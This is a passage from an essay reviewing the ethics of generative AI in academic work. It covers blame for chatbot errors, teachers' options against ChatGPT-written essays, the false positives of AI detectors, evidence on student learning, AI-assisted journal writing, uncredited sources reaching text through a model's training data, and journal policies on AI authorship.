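People may judge their own work less even-handedly than they judge Robin's. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT tended to claim credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for wrong ones, which is the reverse of the asymmetry. Getting students to reflect on their decisions reduced this tendency.

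### Developers and users

Koplin and Hatherley asked in the post whether developers or users should answer for objectionable output. The 2023 paper holds both developers and users responsible for factual errors. In the University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models*, Koplin said that users should answer for the accuracy of any generated text they use, and called for user education and better content moderation. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want developers to stress that output may be inaccurate and to put disclaimers on text that might mislead. They don't explain how to divide the blame when a company oversells its model and a customer fails to check the output.

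The paper mentions bias only as a risk that others have described. It doesn't discuss whether a model should meet a higher standard than the media it learned from, what unbiased writing would be, or whether anyone could achieve it. Its account of blame also fits the ten stories badly. Someone who asks for one story and gets a determined heroine hasn't been careless, because nothing is wrong with that story. Only someone who reads many such stories can see the pattern, and a developer can do that far more easily than a user.

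## When is it acceptable to write essays and papers with AI?

In *Generative AI & Academic Research*, a set of slides on Melbourne Law School's website, Koplin says that student essays and journal articles need different rules. An essay is meant to develop and test a student's thinking, so having ChatGPT write it defeats the purpose. AI tools might help with journal articles, though, because their purpose is to produce useful knowledge. The 2022 blog post deals mostly with students, and Koplin's later work mostly with researchers.

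### The advice to teachers

Koplin and Hatherley doubted that ChatGPT's weaknesses would protect essay assignments for long. When they asked it whether abortion is morally permissible, it listed the competing arguments and took no side. But when they told it to write an essay defending the permissibility of abortion, it wrote a decent short one with three arguments. Teachers would therefore have to change something, and the post discusses five options.

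Koplin and Hatherley considered detection software. Ordinary plagiarism checkers look for sentences that match a published source, and ChatGPT's sentences mostly don't. They thought checkers might learn to recognise patterns in its writing, such as a fixed plan of introduction, three body paragraphs and conclusion. The ChatGPT essay at the top of their own post has four body paragraphs, so the pattern was looser than they thought. They saw a serious risk of punishing students whose own writing resembles ChatGPT's, and they weren't sure that software would catch an essay that a student had lightly edited.

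Two other options relied on gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge. Teachers could set questions on little-known authors rather than, say, Peter Singer on animal ethics. But students could get round this by asking ChatGPT about the position without naming the author, and there are good reasons to teach the famous texts anyway. Teachers could also ask students to apply a theory to current events, such as just war theory to the war in Ukraine, or to find a recent news article and comment on it. ChatGPT gave some plausible answers to the news task, but the articles it discussed didn't exist.

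A more controversial option was to let students use ChatGPT as a writing assistant. It could take over some of the exposition and leave students more energy for argument, though they might lose some writing skills. Teachers would have to give fewer marks for prose and more for analysis, and make sure nobody could pass by submitting a single unedited ChatGPT response. They might also have to give the whole class access and training so that nobody had an unfair advantage.

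Koplin and Hatherley call their last option a "desperate measure": pen-and-paper assessments in class, with no AI within reach.

### Which of it still works?

The two options that relied on gaps in ChatGPT's information no longer work, because chatbots can now search the web and students can paste an obscure article into the conversation. In 2025, the blog published a series of LLM-written posts commenting on recent news, which is roughly the kind of assignment Koplin and Hatherley hoped would be too hard for ChatGPT.

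Stricter marking also works less well now, because it assumed that a single response from a model would be mediocre. Svrluga (2026) recalls in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that some educators said in 2022 that LLMs couldn't write a compelling essay, and now they can. A teacher who sets the pass mark above what a model writes in one attempt will fail many honest students.

The case for supervised exams is much stronger than it was. In March 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave his mathematical economics class a closed-book, take-home midterm because a shooting on campus had left many students too traumatised to sit in a classroom. According to Fortune (2026), 40 of the 86 students scored 100. The class average was 96%, against a usual 65% to 80%, and The Decoder reports that many students gave the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT. Serrano held the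 final in person. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine didn't turn up, and the average fell to 48.6%, the lowest in the course's history. The midterm and final were different tests, and the subject was mathematics, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a gap that large. The final average was also well below those of earlier classes, which suggests that many students hadn't learned the material.

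The problem extends well beyond one class. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) describes research that England's higher education regulator published with Advance HE in November 2026. The research drew on 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. It found that a significant proportion of assessments are unsupervised, and that students can use AI to complete many of them to a high standard with little engagement.

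Exams don't let students research and redraft an argument over several weeks, a drawback that Koplin and Hatherley don't discuss. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism detectors, would rather have universities assess how students develop and defend their work.

### Detectors

The warning about false positives soon came true. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged an average of only 11.6% as AI-written.

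Goldbach still cites the 61% figure against detectors, but it may not hold for current ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. They labeled very few of these essays "AI". Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, and counting that as AI use produced more false alarms. For GPTZero, doing this and also using a looser confidence threshold multiplied false alarms by about ten.

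*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared detectors' scores for 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. It found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and that false-positive rates for the same human texts differed widely between detectors.

Even a low error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in 100 and the errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false accusation. With one error in 1,000 essays, the chance is about 4%. In practice, the errors probably cluster on students whose style resembles a model's, which is the unfairness Koplin and Hatherley had in mind.

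A teacher can now give some weight to an AI detector's flag when a student has copied a whole essay from a chatbot. Lightly edited work is still a problem, partly because the right verdict isn't obvious. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes two ways to classify such work, as AI writing or as human writing with assistance. Which one applies depends on what the university allows, so a detector can't determine it.

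### Do students learn less?

In 2022 there was hardly any evidence on whether writing with AI would leave students less skilled. There is now some. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) is a review of research relevant to schools, although many of its studies involve undergraduates. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, covered it for Education Week that November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who wrote the review, started with 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. (A language model did the first round of screening.)

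Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one of the studies, American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but the improvement disappeared when they later wrote one without it. This isn't quite deskilling, because they lost only the improvement they had with AI. The analysis was also exploratory, and the students who drafted with AI may have differed from the others to begin with. The result of a study of Brazilian undergraduates was closer to deskilling. AI helped them finish a presentation faster but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts.

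Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic. He read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers had hidden bad results, he looked at the 14 studies he could confirm were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their analysis plans in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion. This is only weak reassurance, because nine out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 35% to 87%. An audit reported by Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, gives another reason to distrust tallies in this field, because it found serious flaws in studies combining the evidence on AI in education.

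Deming thinks unenforceable bans on AI are unfair to students, who see their classmates using it and fear falling behind. That supports Koplin and Hatherley's idea of permitting AI, but they may have chosen the wrong use for it. They wanted it to help with the writing so that students could concentrate on the argument, whereas the evidence is more favorable when students write for themselves and use AI for explanation and criticism.

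### Koplin's case for AI in journals

By May 2024 Koplin was defending researchers who write with AI. His article in The Conversation, *AI-assisted writing is quietly booming in academic journals*, starts with papers whose authors had forgotten to delete the phrase "as an AI language model". He also cites a study of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "commendable" and "meticulously". Based on how much more common these words became after ChatGPT's release, 1% of all journal articles from 2023 may have contained AI-generated text. This method can estimate how common AI writing is, but it can't identify which authors used AI, since any one author may use these words without it.

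The use of AI in academic writing has grown since. United Nations University's *The Silent Revolution* describes an analysis of 1.1 million papers from 2020 to 2024, which suggests that a fifth of computer science papers may now include AI-generated content.

Koplin has two objections to banning all AI-generated text, as the journal Science did. First, nobody could enforce the ban, because detectors were unreliable and authors could disguise AI text by rewording it. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector, which he says had 26% accuracy and a 9% false positive rate. (The 26% was the share of AI-written text it caught, not its overall accuracy.) Second, a ban would lose the benefits of careful use, which can speed up writing and so help advance knowledge.

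Koplin thinks the most serious danger is that errors will go unnoticed. When he asked ChatGPT to draw a mushroom out of keyboard characters, it produced something closer to a snail. Anyone can see that mistake, but a mistake in a summary of the scientific literature is much harder to spot. Humans also make serious errors that peer review often misses, so he wants journals to get better at catching errors whatever their cause.

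The practical objection is weaker now that some detectors rarely flag human work as wholly AI-written, but the argument from benefits doesn't depend on that objection. The weak point is Koplin's remedy, which is to catch errors. He says this is "more achievable than policing AI usage" but gives no evidence, and he has just said that peer review often fails. If AI also lets people write more papers, reviewers will have more to check.

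The slides, which he made while a journal paper on the subject was forthcoming, are more specific. Koplin approves of using AI to generate and test ideas, do routine writing and drafting, and even produce whole arguments. He objects to adopting its output without questioning it, sprinkling a paper with citations it suggests, and having it summarise work the author hasn't read carefully. His students had handed in ChatGPT summaries that got details of the papers completely wrong.

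At the time, some journals had no restrictions on AI use, the Nature journals required disclosure, PLOS ONE required a detailed account of the use, and Science prohibited it. Koplin thought journals should allow good uses and, ideally, not require authors to disclose them, since disclosure might discourage people. This unusually permissive view rests partly on his account of why plagiarism is bad. He argued that plagiarism separates ideas from the criticism they have already received and gives prestige to the wrong person. He didn't think the second problem applied to LLMs, because a chatbot has no career to damage.

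### The debt to Smith

Somebody else's career might suffer, though. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which Koplin co-wrote, describes a hypothetical scholar who gives ChatGPT fragments of an argument and gets back a fluent paragraph. It seems to be just what the scholar was trying to say, so the scholar puts it in the essay. But its sequence of ideas closely follows an obscure paper, Smith (1975), which was part of the model's training data. The scholar has never heard of Smith and ChatGPT doesn't mention her, so the essay relies on her ideas without giving her credit.

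The scholar's share of the blame depends on how Smith's ideas got in:

- If the scholar gave the model Smith's article and didn't read it properly, this is ordinary negligence.
- If the model found her work through a web search, there is a trail that somebody could have followed.
- If the ideas came from what the model absorbed in training, there may be no trail at all, and this is the case that worries the authors most.

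Misconduct rules don't handle this last case well. Most codes count plagiarism as misconduct even when it is unintentional, as in cryptomnesia, where people mistake a remembered idea for their own. But the rules assume that the writer has come across the source. Here the scholar has neither copied nor forgotten anything, and had no opportunity to cite Smith. If a human colleague had given the scholar Smith's idea as his own, he could take some of the blame, but a language model can't.

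A scholar who discloses their use of AI by publishing every prompt and draft no longer takes undeserved credit, but Smith still gets none. Scholarship can suffer too. If García found a mistake in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981, readers who don't know that the idea is Smith's may have to redo that work.

Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars check AI text against the literature, using plagiarism software, academic search tools or LLMs. They also suggest including a statement that the text may resemble published work, and that developers improve attribution. Plagiarism software seems the least promising of these, since the model will probably have put another scholar's idea into new words.

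They concede that a model might have reached Smith's idea by chance, even if she had never written her paper. Usually nobody can tell whether this happened, so it is hard to say whether she was wronged. This may matter less than they suggest, because scholars are expected to cite important earlier work whether or not it influenced them. Anyone who finds Smith's paper should therefore cite it, however the idea arose. It is harder to say how long scholars have to search for such work.

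This only partly fits Koplin's tolerance of AI text in 2024. In The Conversation he distinguished AI text from plagiarism because plagiarists take credit that "ought to have gone to the original author", while an AI tool may not deserve any. The Smith example shows that AI text can have an original author too. It also gives journals a reason to want the disclosure that he had hoped to avoid. He can still oppose a ban, and he could treat the missing citation as another failure of quality control. But catching errors won't be enough, because a paper can be accurate and well argued and still owe its main idea to Smith.

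### Could the AI be an author?

A model that contributes ideas could be credited as an author. Some early papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, and many publishers then prohibited the practice. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an influential standards body, says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work.

In January 2024, Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie and Oxford, challenged this reasoning in *AI Authorship*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog. He points out that many human co-authors can't take responsibility either. Somebody who joins a scientific paper to analyse the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to check the analysis, so sometimes nobody can take responsibility for the whole paper. Levy accepts that papers should have some human authors for now, but thinks it is arbitrary to hold machines to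 a standard that journals don't apply to people. He later made this argument in the Journal of Medical Ethics.

The obvious reply is that the data analyst can explain her analysis, correct it and lose her reputation over it, whereas a chatbot can't be held responsible for anything. Levy's argument works against requiring every author to answer for the whole paper, but not against requiring each to answer for some part of it. One commenter on his post also feared that treating machines as co-authors would give the human authors an excuse to check the work less.

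The philosophy journal *Ethics* took the opposite side in December 2025. Its policy, which appears in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, excludes AI authors because authors must take full moral and legal responsibility for their assertions, arguments and sources. Under the policy, presenting AI-generated sentences or objections as one's own is plagiarism. Authors must disclose which AI tools they used and how, and may need to find the original source of an idea. The journal says that crediting ChatGPT with an objection could be like crediting a colleague who was only repeating Rawls.

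That last requirement is close to the search Earp and colleagues recommend, but it isn't easy to meet. In the comments on Daily Nous, Fritz Allhoff said an author can simply ask ChatGPT where an objection comes from and look up the sources. Daniel Weltman doubted that the chatbot's answer would be accurate, because the process that turns training text into output obscures the link between them.

The policy is less strict than it looks. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, explained in the same thread that authors may use ChatGPT to edit their own sentences, even without acknowledgement, because the ideas and words are still theirs. But he wanted Kenny Easwaran to disclose that Claude had written the code for the diagrams in one of his papers. Ethics differs from Koplin mainly on originality. Other things being equal, the journal prefers work whose ideas come from the author, while Koplin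 asks only whether the work produces useful knowledge and would accept an entire argument from a machine.

At a bioethics conference in December 2025, Earp (2025) explored an intermediate case in *Doing ethics with AI*, in which an LLM's role resembles that of a "junior author".

The labelled posts in Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted* series are easier to defend than most of these cases, because no human takes credit for the prose. They are unedited output from o3, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The organisers wanted to see whether a model could shed light on a moral problem as well as mimic the blog's style, and which moral frameworks it would favour or neglect. But if o3 borrowed an argument from somebody like Smith, readers wouldn't learn that from the label.
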